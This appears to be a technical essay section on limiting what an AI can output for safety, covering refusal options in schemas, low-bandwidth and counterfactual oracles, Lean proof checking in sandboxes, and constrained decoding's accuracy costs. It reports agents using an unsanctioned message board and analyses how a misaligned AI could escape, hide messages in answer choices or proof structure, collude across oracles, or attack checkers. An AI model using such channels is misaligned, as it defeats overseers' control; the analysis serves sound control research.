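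Adding an explicit refusal option greatly reduced harmful answers for most of the models Chen and colleagues tried it on. The share of harmful answers fell from 34.3% to 1.3% for GPT-4o and from 66.0% to 1.0% for Qwen3-Max. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, it fell only from 70.0% to 64.7%. Llama used the refusal option in just 2.0% of cases but refused in its own words in another 33.3%. A strict decoder would have blocked those replies, which is a good reason to keep a refusal path outside the schema even when the schema includes one.

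Models also tend to pick an answer when none is right, even if the question is harmless. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from each of 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and let models reply "ABSTAIN". They told the models to abstain if no option was valid, and that a wrong choice would lose a point while abstaining would lose none. The models still chose a wrong option, at rates ranging from 9.9% (Gemini-3.0-Flash) to 52.2% (GPT-4.1-nano). Claude Sonnet 5 did so 20.7% of the time.

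Ignorance explains only part of this, because GPT-5-mini still picked a wrong option 12.8% of the time when the correct one was removed from questions it had answered correctly in every earlier run. Changing the penalty to half a point or two points made almost no difference. Clear instructions helped more. When Kim and Jung mentioned only the penalty, Gemini-3.0-Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had previously got right, compared with 9.1% when they also said that there might be no valid option. A developer should therefore explain in the prompt when to use "none of these", and test with requests that fit none of the options.

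A "none of the above" option can also attract answers when another option is correct. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), InternVL 2.5-8B's accuracy at identifying birds in photographs fell from 61.4% to 55.7% when researchers added the option to questions that already had a correct answer. For the furniture shop, that mistake sends a customer to the contact page unnecessarily, which usually does little harm. It matters more if a person has to handle every "none of these" answer.

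### Choosing schemas and screening requests

A refusal option in the schema doesn't stop a hostile requester who can leave it out. Whoever runs the application should therefore write the schemas, and can offer a few tested ones if users need different formats. A provider that accepts schemas from customers has to provide its own way for the model to refuse, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Providers and developers should screen the prompt, schema and finished output together, because a filter that receives only the answer "3" can't be used to determine what the user asked or what the third option was. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes classifiers that monitor both inputs and outputs, but only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores with the generated text, which they could use to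 screen for a wider range of harms.

The check on the output should finish before the user sees any of it. Some services stream an answer while the model is still writing, so a filter that stops the answer halfway has already let the user see the first half. Waiting for the check adds almost no delay to a one-word answer, but the delay is more noticeable for a long record, and a developer may be tempted to drop the check to save time.

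Screening will also block some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers can decline requests for harmless cybersecurity and beneficial biology work. People doing such work need someone who can review a refusal. Otherwise they will learn to reword requests until one gets through, as an attacker would.

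## Few-bit answers and checkable proofs from an AI that may be misaligned

Screening requests doesn't help when the danger comes from a misaligned model, which may foresee the effects of its answers better than the people who read them. Well before current language models, researchers considered how to use such a system. They usually imagined an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists several ways to control one. For example, its operators could limit it to yes-or-no answers, or reset it after each question so that it can't manipulate its users gradually.

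### A list without dangerous answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed the yes-or-no idea into a general design, the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and would rather escape than do anything else. In their model, the oracle answers a question with either an ordinary output (*o*<sub>1</sub>, ..., *o<sub>n</sub>*), which ends the episode, or *e*, which eventually gets it released and brings the highest possible reward. The output *e* might be a persuasive argument, a bribe, or a useful-looking design with a hidden purpose. An oracle that can say anything will therefore always choose *e*.

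The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list *L*, and its operators have left out anything that might work as *e*. It still prefers *e* but cannot send it. For more general questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. That estimate is a guess, since nobody knows how few words a very intelligent system would need to persuade someone.

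The list keeps the oracle from escaping but gives it no reason to answer well, so the design also needs a reward. Suppose *L* contains the names of companies and the question is which stock will perform best over the next week. The operators read the answer, act on it if they wish, wait a week and then rank the stocks. If *r(o)* is the rank of the company that the oracle named, with 1 the best, the reward is

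$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

where |*L*| is the number of answers on the list. With five companies, naming the best performer earns (5 − 1)/4 = 1. The second earns 0.75, the third 0.5, the fourth 0.25 and the last 0.

This reward doesn't quite match the question. Suppose one company has a 40% chance of coming first and a 60% chance of coming last, while another is certain to come second. Naming the risky company earns 0.4 on average and naming the safe one earns 0.75, so the oracle names a company with no chance of being the best. An investor who cares only about the top performer should set the reward to 1 for first place and 0 for everything else. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the list and the reward together define the question.

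Some answers are hard to score even afterwards. If the oracle recommends a research project and the operators fund it, they won't know how the alternatives would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random from the list and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. Judges can compare the projects subjectively, but this rewards the oracle for choosing a project that impresses them, which may not be a good one.

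### Safe answers that are dangerous together

The oracle must also optimize only for the reward for its current answer. If it optimizes for what happens after many questions, it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but together lead to its release.

Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose the operators believe that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question needs a 10-bit answer. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle then has 32 possible outputs, and the operators may have examined all of them. Together, however, the two oracles can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, which nobody has examined. If one of those messages would get both oracles released, each has a reason to supply its half.

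Whether this is a real risk depends on when the operators can check the first half of the answer. Suppose they want to locate a gas leak in a city with 32 districts of 32 streets each. The first oracle names a district, and inspectors measure the gas there. If the district is right, the operators give the oracle its reward and shut it down before asking a second oracle for the street. Each oracle gets the most reward by telling the truth, so the location of the leak determines the combined message.

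A lock with 1,024 combinations is different because nobody can test half a combination. The operators therefore can't reward the first oracle until the second has answered, and by then they have read the whole message. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions for this design break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time.

No list or decoder can make an AI care only about the current question. Resetting an oracle deletes its memory of earlier questions but leaves its preferences unchanged. The low-bandwidth design therefore needs less than full alignment, but it does need an AI that cares only about the current question, and the operators can't confirm this by reading its answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar assumption about systems that predict text or camera images. It assumes they are myopic,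 meaning that they make each output the best prediction they can and never choose an early output to make later predictions easier.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

The operators always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so the answer can change the outcome it describes. If investors buy a stock because the oracle named it, the price goes up. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose outcome doesn't depend on the answer, such as which of five cities will get the most rain, or questions that are "top answer preserving". For the second kind, they add a blank answer ∅ to the list and require that

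$$\arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}(R(o') \mid o = \varnothing) = \arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}(R(o'))$$

The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle had output nothing, and the right side is the answer that scores best when people read it. If the two are the same, the forecast may still move the market, but it doesn't change which answer scores best.

Suppose five stocks would gain 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% without a forecast, and a forecast would add a fixed number of percentage points to the gain of whichever stock it names.

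| Company named | Gain without a forecast | Reward if naming adds 0.5 points | Reward if naming adds 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4% | 0.75 | 1 |
| C | 3% | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 2% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| E | 1% | 0 | 0.5 |

With the small effect, A is the best answer either way, so the question passes. With the large effect, naming C raises its gain to 5.5%, above A's 5%. The oracle then earns the full reward for naming A, B or C, so the question fails. An oracle that wants C to receive the money can name C without losing any reward. It could also use its choice among the three to send a hidden message, as a misaligned email sorter could with borderline emails.

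Real markets could be worse because a recommendation moves some stocks much more than others. If A usually wins but a small, rarely traded company jumps whenever the oracle names it, naming that company may earn the oracle the highest expected reward, in which case even an oracle with no hidden aim would name it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids this incentive. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone and an automatic process scores it later. The oracle receives a reward only in those cases, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

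They tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones. When people could read a prediction, the company's actual profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, it made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A network rewarded for public accuracy would have scored best by predicting 10.5, because the profit would then have been 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would have been exactly right, but 6.3 of that profit would have come from the forecast.

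The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, since it gains nothing by manipulating the people who read them. But its safety then depends entirely on the AI caring only about its reward. An AI restricted to a short list of answers can only choose from that list, even if it ignores its reward.

### The argument for few-bit answers

The case for asking a possibly misaligned AI a question with a few permitted answers has three premises:

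1. The AI can affect the world only through its answer.
2. No answer on the list, alone or combined with other answers, will lead people to release the AI or give it more power.
3. No wrong answer on the list would cause a disaster if people acted on it.

If all three are true, the worst outcome is a mistake that the operators can tolerate. The third premise isn't part of Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, in which escape is the only danger. But an answer can do great harm without freeing the AI, for example by recommending the wrong one of two vaccines for a whole population.

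Isolation can fail in ways that the operators haven't thought of. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents using an unsanctioned message board during a hacking evaluation in July 2026. Those agents had tools, whereas an oracle needs none, so its operators have fewer routes to close. That is a good reason to prefer an oracle to an agent, but the operators still have to find every route, including response times and error messages.

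The premise about the list is easiest to defend when the list is short. People can think through what would follow from "yes" and from "no" even if the AI is far more intelligent than they are, because it still can't add a third option. They can't do this for every possible 300-character message. They also have to compile the list without the AI's help, because the AI could put something dangerous on it.

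How much the premise about wrong answers matters depends on the stakes. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) imagine a player who can open one of *N* doors, one of which hides a prize. An oracle knows where the prize is, but it may be hostile. A random guess wins with probability 1/*N*, and following the oracle wins whenever it is friendly, so the player should follow it if the probability that it is friendly is greater than 1/*N*. With ten doors, the player should follow an oracle that is 85% likely to be hostile, because the 15% chance that it is friendly is higher than the 10% chance of guessing correctly.

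This works because a wrong door costs nothing except the prize. Suppose instead that one door causes a loss 100 times as large as the prize, and the player can also walk away. A hostile oracle will name that door. Following the advice is then better than walking away only if

$$p \times 1 - (1 - p) \times 100 > 0$$

which requires *p* to be above 100/101, or about 99%. The questions that people would most want a superhuman AI to answer, such as which of two plans for controlling later AIs is safer, probably resemble the second game.

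Errors are harder to catch when their effects are delayed. Miller and colleagues expect a hostile chess oracle to recommend moves that look strong but prove bad several moves later. An oracle could also name a stock that rises all week and then collapses, and still earn the full reward. They propose training friendly and hostile chess oracles, randomly assigning one to a weaker player, and measuring when the player benefits from listening. Comparing oracles that can only suggest a move with oracles that can give a longer justification could also show whether longer messages help the player or the hostile oracle more. They call the oracle approach only moderately promising and expect it to work for a short period at best.

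### Proofs that a program can check

Operators have much less reason to fear a wrong answer if they can check it before acting on it. In mathematics, they can write a theorem in a formal language such as Lean and have the AI supply a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that the proof follows from the axioms by permitted steps. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that the kernel's result doesn't depend on how the AI found the proof, so even a lucky guess counts if it passes. The result doesn't depend on the AI's motives either.

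A proof can be millions of lines long, but the operators need to see only whether the checker accepted it, which is one bit. Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* proposes a filter that reports only that bit. The AI has ten minutes to submit a proof, and the filter reports the result after exactly ten minutes, so the AI can't signal through the timing.

If the filter reports success, the theorem is proved, but a failure may mean that the theorem is false, that the AI couldn't prove it, or that the AI withheld its proof. The operators should therefore never treat "no proof found" as evidence that a theorem is false. The AI could also send a message by choosing which problems to leave unsolved, with up to one bit for each problem it can solve.

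Hubinger and colleagues objected in 2023 that this would be of little use, because people can formally verify almost none of the outputs they want from an AI. They also warned that proof checkers remain vulnerable to attack, especially if a person then reads the output.

By late 2026, AI systems were producing many checkable proofs. In *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences on a budget of $50 each, and every solution was a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. Solutions cost about $10 on average. With $200 per conjecture, the best model, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44 of a random sample of 100. Most of these conjectures had probably received little attention.

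OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published in October 2026, announced a much broader set of results from an internal model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the release contained 722 papers, and about 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI soon retracted three of the papers over a sign error, and none of those three came with any Lean code.

Computers can also check proofs far too long for anyone to read. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of Claude agents wrote in eleven days, using 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a separate effort to formalize the theorem, compiled the code himself and ran the standard checking tool on it.

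Software can be checkable too. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, into Lean and proved the new version correct for every input. This use of proof differs from containment verification, which covers the software around a model rather than what the model writes.

Part of the 2023 objection is therefore out of date, since verifiable outputs now include research mathematics and useful programs. The rest still applies to most of what people ask an AI for. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* argues that no such checker can exist for claims about the world that a system has learned from data, because axioms and definitions alone don't settle whether those claims are true. A proof can't establish which stock will rise or whether a drug works. It can establish that a program for analysing the drug trial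 computes the intended statistic, but not that the patients' results were entered honestly.

### What the checker guarantees

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes several levels of checking. In everyday use, Lean's editor shows two blue ticks next to a proved theorem. The ticks protect an honest author against mistakes, but they can appear even if the theorem relies on an earlier result that contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. A command that lists the theorem's axioms shows whether the proof depends on "sorry". It also shows any axioms the author has added, which matters because a false axiom can be used to prove anything.

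Neither check is enough against an author who wants to deceive. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in its malicious category and recommends its strictest procedure for high-risk cases, including unaligned AI. In this procedure, the operators write the theorem in a trusted file. The tool Comparator then builds the AI's proof in a sandbox, exports it in a plain format, and checks it outside the sandbox. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, a registry of Lean packages, an accepted proof is guaranteed to prove the same statement as the trusted file, use only permitted axioms, and pass Lean's kernel check.

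The sandbox is necessary because Lean code can run arbitrary programs while the computer is compiling it. An AI could submit a file that attacks the checker, or the rest of the computer, before the checker has examined a single step. Adamczewski therefore split each attempt across three containers, none with network access:

1. The model works on its proof in one container, and only the text of the proof leaves it.
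2. A container with a clean copy of Lean compiles that text, so any hidden program runs there.
3. The last container compares the compiled proof with a trusted copy of the conjecture and sends every step through the kernel again.

The model gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of Lean, because that copy never leaves the first container. The operators still have to trust the kernel, the comparison program and the isolation between the containers. Reservoir's page adds the operating system and the hardware to that list, and describes a workaround for a known vulnerability in the sandbox that Comparator uses.

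Checkers can also have bugs. Xena mentions a soundness bug in Lean, the kind of fault that can let a kernel accept an invalid proof. Comparator can therefore also run nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. An AI would then need a single proof that exploits a flaw in each checker to get a false theorem past both. Adamczewski's own cross-check shows that tools can disagree without any attack. Comparator rejected solutions to five of the 147 conjectures because of an unusual defect in the conjectures' formalization. It also accepted two proofs on which the original checker had run out of resources, for a total of 144.

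No checker can verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Four days after OpenAI's release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. Xena later looked at 290 of the theorems with Lean code and reported that for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem (quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and some of the formalizations were probably unfinished.

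A misaligned AI could exploit the same gap deliberately if it wrote the statement as well as the proof. It might define a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, and the kernel would correctly accept the result. So a person has to write the statement or check every definition in it. That is much less work than reading the proof, but for software it can be difficult. For example, an obvious requirement for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, but a program can satisfy that for every input and still leak information through its running time.

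### Reading the proof

A hostile AI poses little danger to someone who sees only the word "accepted", but people usually want more than that. Mathematicians value a proof largely for its ideas. Readers discussing Christiano's post cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which also brought major progress on a broader conjecture.

Reading the proof reopens a very wide channel. Christiano warns that a valid proof could encode a threat that tricks its reader into giving the AI more influence. The kernel checks only the logic, so an AI can put anything in the comments and in the names of its intermediate results. Software can delete the comments and replace the names with numbers, but the AI still chooses which intermediate results to prove and in what order. In a proof as long as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, one free choice per line between two equivalent forms would let the AI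 hide 13 million bits, or about 1.6 megabytes of text.

As a remedy, Christiano proposes recovering a proof that the AI didn't pick. The filter asks a series of separate AIs one question each, starting with whether there is a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on. Once an AI finds one, the filter works out the proof's digits in order by asking whether a proof of that length begins with 0, then extending the beginning one digit at a time. Suppose the shortest proofs are 010, 101 and 110. An AI can find a proof beginning with 0, so the filter keeps the 0. None begins with 00, so the next digit must be 1, and 010 completes the proof. The result is a canonical form, the first of the shortest proofs in numerical order.

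The operators release each AI that submits a valid proof and destroy each one that doesn't. An AI can't fake success, because the filter checks the proof. The AI that is asked for a proof beginning with 0 could steer the operators towards 110 only by withholding such a proof and accepting its own destruction. Christiano first argued that an AI that cares most about its own release would never do this.

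Readers objected that separate AIs can coordinate without communicating. If each can work out how the others will reason, they might all withhold the shorter or earlier proofs so that a proof carrying their message gets through. The AI that this frees could then reward or restore the rest. Christiano replied that an AI with the right preferences would gain nothing from this, but later added a note to the post saying that the scheme doesn't work at all. Like the two 5-bit oracles, it fails because each answer is safe only if the AIs don't treat the whole series as a single decision.

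Even if a scheme removed the AI's influence entirely, the problem the operators posed could still have dangerous solutions. If they ask for a molecule that passes a formal test for killing cancer cells, the first one in numerical order might also kill healthy cells, because most molecules that pass the test do.

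## What restriction costs in accuracy and usefulness

Output restrictions also apply to honest models and honest users, and they have three drawbacks. A model may give worse answers than it would in free text. Some tasks become impossible, however good the model is. Someone also has to design, test and update the schema. These drawbacks are minor for the email sorter, because choosing one of three words takes little reasoning and the company needs nothing else. They become more serious when a model has to solve a hard problem before it can fill in a field, or when the useful part of what it has read doesn't fit any field.

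### The claim that formats hurt reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares five models' answers to the same questions with and without a required format such as JSON. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76.0% right in free text but 49.3% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.1% to 48.9%. Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more.

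Some of the harm came from the order of the fields. Another task was to join the last letters of several names, and with OpenAI's JSON mode on, every reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. Because models generate text in sequence, the answer was written before any reasoning. JSON mode doesn't enforce a developer's schema, but with the newer GPT-4o mini, Tam and colleagues could test a setting that does. With an enforced schema, GPT-4o mini scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in free text. On the last-letter task, it scored slightly higher with the schema, at 86.1% compared with 83.1%.

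Format restrictions did much less harm, and sometimes helped, when the model had to choose from a list. In JSON mode, Gemini 1.5 Flash became clearly better at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases, perhaps because limiting the possible answers reduces selection errors. So even the paper that started the dispute gives little reason to avoid enums for tasks like sorting email.

Kurt rejected the conclusion in *Say What You Mean*, a 2024 reply on the blog of the structured-generation company .txt, and argued that the comparison was unfair.

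### A theorem that constrained decoding does no harm

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, backed a similar objection with a proof. They hold fixed the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning the model has already written. Let *Y*\* be the correct answer and *P*(*Y*\*) the probability that the model writes it without a constraint. Let *Z<sub>t</sub>* be the total probability of the tokens that the constraint permits at step *t* on the way to *Y*\*. If the constraint permits *Y*\*, masking changes its probability to

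$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(Y^*)$$

because no *Z<sub>t</sub>* can be greater than 1. The correct answer becomes strictly more likely if the mask removes at least one token that the model might have chosen along the way. Suppose a model writes the correct number, 28, with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts a sentence. A mask that allows only numbers raises the probability of 28 to 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. The result also holds for an engine that always takes the most probable token, since removing other tokens can't displace a correct one that was already ahead.

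Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of constraint. A format constraint enforces a structure such as JSON but lets the answer field hold any string. A validity constraint also rules out answers that can't be right, such as a number above 999 in a competition whose answers run from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint dictates part of the model's reasoning, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step". The theorem gives no assurance for reasoning constraints, because they can exclude good reasoning along with bad.

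In experiments with open models of up to 32 billion parameters, adding format and validity constraints without changing the prompt either maintained or raised accuracy. Most of the reliable gain came from validity constraints. On the last-letter task with four names, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6% both without a constraint and with the format enforced, but 71.0% when the answer had to be exactly four letters. In one case, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". With the four-letter constraint, it answered "oyaa". The larger Qwen3.5-27B gained less, rising from 93.9% to 95.7%. The step-by-step opening usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 6.6 percentage points.

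### What the two sides measured

Tam and colleagues asked whether a model reasons worse when a developer asks for JSON instead of free text. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether enforcing JSON does further harm once the prompt has asked for it. These are different questions, so both groups can be right. In the October experiments, reasoning inside a JSON field often remained worse than reasoning freely and formatting afterwards, even with constraints on in both cases. On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned freely and formatted afterwards.

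The two papers also count correct answers differently. Tam and colleagues had another model find the answer in each reply, whatever its form. In the theorem, a right answer in the wrong form counts as wrong. This stricter rule explains some very large gains, such as Gemma 2 9B's rise from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K when Nguyen and colleagues enforced the JSON they had asked for. Without enforcement, only 0.2% of its replies parsed. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that the same model wrapped every JSON reply in code-block markers, although 88.4% of the answers inside were right, so the constraint mostly fixed the format.

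*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding. It tested six open models on three reasoning tasks in four formats, using the same prompts with and without enforcement. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed it when the prompt only asked for the format. Models tended to write less when asked for a format (the median reply was 162 tokens shorter), and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most.

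Enforcement also raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers even in invalid replies. If they had marked those answers wrong, accuracy would have been about 32% without enforcement and 51% with it, assuming validity and correctness were unrelated. Whether constrained decoding appears slightly harmful or very helpful therefore depends on how invalid replies are scored.

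When a developer adds a restriction as a safety control, the relevant comparison is with the existing system, which usually writes free text. Galeone and colleagues show that this comparison can differ greatly from the one in the theorem. In free text, Gemma 2 9B answered 80.4% of the GSM8K problems correctly, but a program that expects JSON could use none of those answers. When they enforced JSON without mentioning the format in the prompt, 15.3% of the model's replies were both correct and valid. Usable answers rose, as the theorem predicts, but the model lost most of its ability to solve the problems. A developer should therefore describe the format in the prompt as well as enforce it.

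The theorem also does not cover how much more likely a wrong but valid answer becomes, and this gap matters more for safety. In the earlier example of a model that must reply "Allow" or "Block", suppose "Block" is correct. Masking improves accuracy by raising the probability of "Block" from 9% to 10%, but it also raises the probability of an unconditional "Allow" from 0.9% to 90%. According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), *The Constraint Tax* recommends reporting the rate of wrong but valid answers separately from accuracy and validity, which would expose this problem.

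### Experiments on reflection, code and tool calls

In Zhou's experiment with five error labels, Qwen3-8B tried to answer questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, and after each failure it wrote a note to guide its next attempt. It solved 50 of 100 questions with free-text notes and 38 with notes in the fixed format. With the fixed format, it failed 23 questions it had solved with free text and solved 11 it had missed. The difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Zhou had also picked the questions based on how free-text reflection had done on them earlier, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

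The evidence from code is firmer. Biagiola and colleagues also measured how many programs passed their tests under the overly strict TypeScript checker described earlier. At the least random setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of one benchmark's problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. In one problem, a smaller model's natural solution called a function, "isPalindrome", before defining it. After the letters "is", the checker allowed only existing functions, so the model chose "isNaN", which tests for something else. The resulting program compiled but gave the wrong result.

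A grammar that covers the whole language can improve accuracy. Biagiola and colleagues tested this with TOML, a simple configuration file format. They then removed one trivial option from the grammar, the space that people usually put before an equals sign. The table gives the share of files that exactly matched the reference.

| Model | No constraint | Complete grammar | No space allowed before "=" |
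|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model most, because that model made the most syntax errors. Banning the space left every configuration expressible, but the largest model almost always ran out of time or tokens. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the ban excludes the exact text the model would have written. Anyone who tightens a grammar for safety should check that it still allows the model's usual way of writing a correct answer.

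Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks, and the results show which mistakes schema enforcement can fix. On a receipt, two models wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Enforcement fixed this completely. Across all tasks, it raised Llama 3.2 1B's content score from 77.1% to 98.6% with one engine, while the unconstrained 3B version scored 77.7%. It didn't help when Qwen3 0.6B was asked to search the web and then send an email, because the model produced only the search and the schema accepted a single call. The scoring was also lenient. A call earned full marks if its fields were present, so an email containing only the numbers 1 to 5 counted as a success.

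The same limit appears in tool calls by somewhat larger models. In a test reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing the schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid calls by 15.5 percentage points but its share of correct calls by only 5.5. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement changed nothing.

### Results for more recent models

Most of these losses come from small or old models. Lee and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, and found little or no loss from asking for a format. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also did as well or better when the provider enforced JSON.

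*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that Haiku 4.5's accuracy on 100 hard mathematics problems fell from 88.7% in free text to 52.5% with a long JSON schema, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. But 49% of Haiku's JSON replies had hit the length limit, and it scored 84.0% when the limit was four times as long. With a short schema that had one field for reasoning, it did no worse than in free text. Truncation isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini lost 28 points without hitting the limit. Fan argues that formatting competes with reasoning when a model is already near the edge of its ability.

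Strong models might therefore still lose accuracy on very hard problems. Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems in free text and 91.0% in JSON, a difference of seven problems that could be due to chance. Fan asked for formats in the prompt and used providers' JSON and tool settings, but didn't test strict schema decoding. None of the experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026. Current models probably lose little on ordinary tasks if they have room to reason, but it seems nobody has measured the loss well on problems at the limit of their ability.

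### Reasoning first, then constraining the answer

The tightest schemas are the best safety controls, but they leave the model no room to write out its reasoning. When Fan allowed GPT-4o only an answer field, its score fell from 56.3% to 17.0%, and adding a reasoning field raised it to 58.7%. One theoretical reason is that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps lets it do more. Lee and colleagues summarize *CRANE* (2025) as proving that a model with a finite set of outputs and no reasoning tokens can solve only the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve.

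The remedy is to let the model reason in free text and apply the constraint only to the final answer. Developers can do this in several ways:

- Two calls: the model answers freely in the first, and a second call converts that answer into the required format.
- Delimiters: *CRANE* turns the grammar on when the model writes an opening symbol and off when it writes the closing one.
- A trigger: in *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the constraint begins after a chosen token. A badly chosen trigger can appear too early and cut the reasoning short, so the October experiments used the marker with which the model would have ended its reply.
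- Built-in thinking: a reasoning model writes its working in a separate block, and the constraint applies after that block closes.

Lee and colleagues found that two calls significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Built-in thinking improved it in 43 and worsened it in 11. Two calls roughly double the number of tokens, while the trigger method added fewer than 15 tokens in the October experiments.

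None of this raises the capacity of the final answer. The email sorter can write a page of reasoning, and its label will still carry at most 1.58 bits. But the reasoning is unrestricted text, so the software has to withhold it from whatever acts on the label. If the reasoning and the label come from separate calls, the second model reads text that a planted email may have influenced, so it also has to be a quarantined model without tools.

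The switch from free to constrained text can also fail. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes a model that runs out of tokens while still reasoning and leaves an empty answer. In a worse failure, the engine waits for the end of a reasoning block that the model never opened, so the constraint never starts and the whole answer is free text. The paper's fix is to require the first token to either open the reasoning block or start a permitted answer. A separate check on the finished answer would catch both failures.

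### Tasks that a restricted system can't do

Better decoding can't help when the task needs information that the restriction removes. A user might tell an assistant, "Do whatever John asks in his latest email." John may ask for anything, so no model can write the plan until something has read the email. A plan fixed in advance would need a branch for every possibility. Four successive decisions with five options each already give 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 paths, and none of them covers a request outside those options.

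An agent that decides each step as it goes doesn't need every branch written out in advance, but it can safely act on what it reads only if the typed values contain what the next step needs. This is why performance fell most on workplace chat and bug reports in the tests described earlier, where the bug-fixing agent succeeded a third less often.

Free text often contains conditions that a schema's author didn't foresee. Suppose a customer writes, "Cancel my order unless it has shipped, in which case send it to my sister." If the schema offers only "cancel", "return" and "change address", the quarantined model has to pick one, and any choice drops part of the request. The privileged model gets no sign that anything is missing. A stronger privileged model wouldn't help, because nothing in its input mentions the sister. An "other" option that sends the message to a person would preserve the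 request, but it would take staff time.

A restriction on code can exclude whole categories of work. The TypeScript checker that Biagiola and colleagues tested doesn't support imports or user-defined types, so it can handle short, self-contained functions but not repairs to a real software project. The measured loss of ten percentage points therefore doesn't include the tasks that the checker rules out.

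### An explanation that only auditors read

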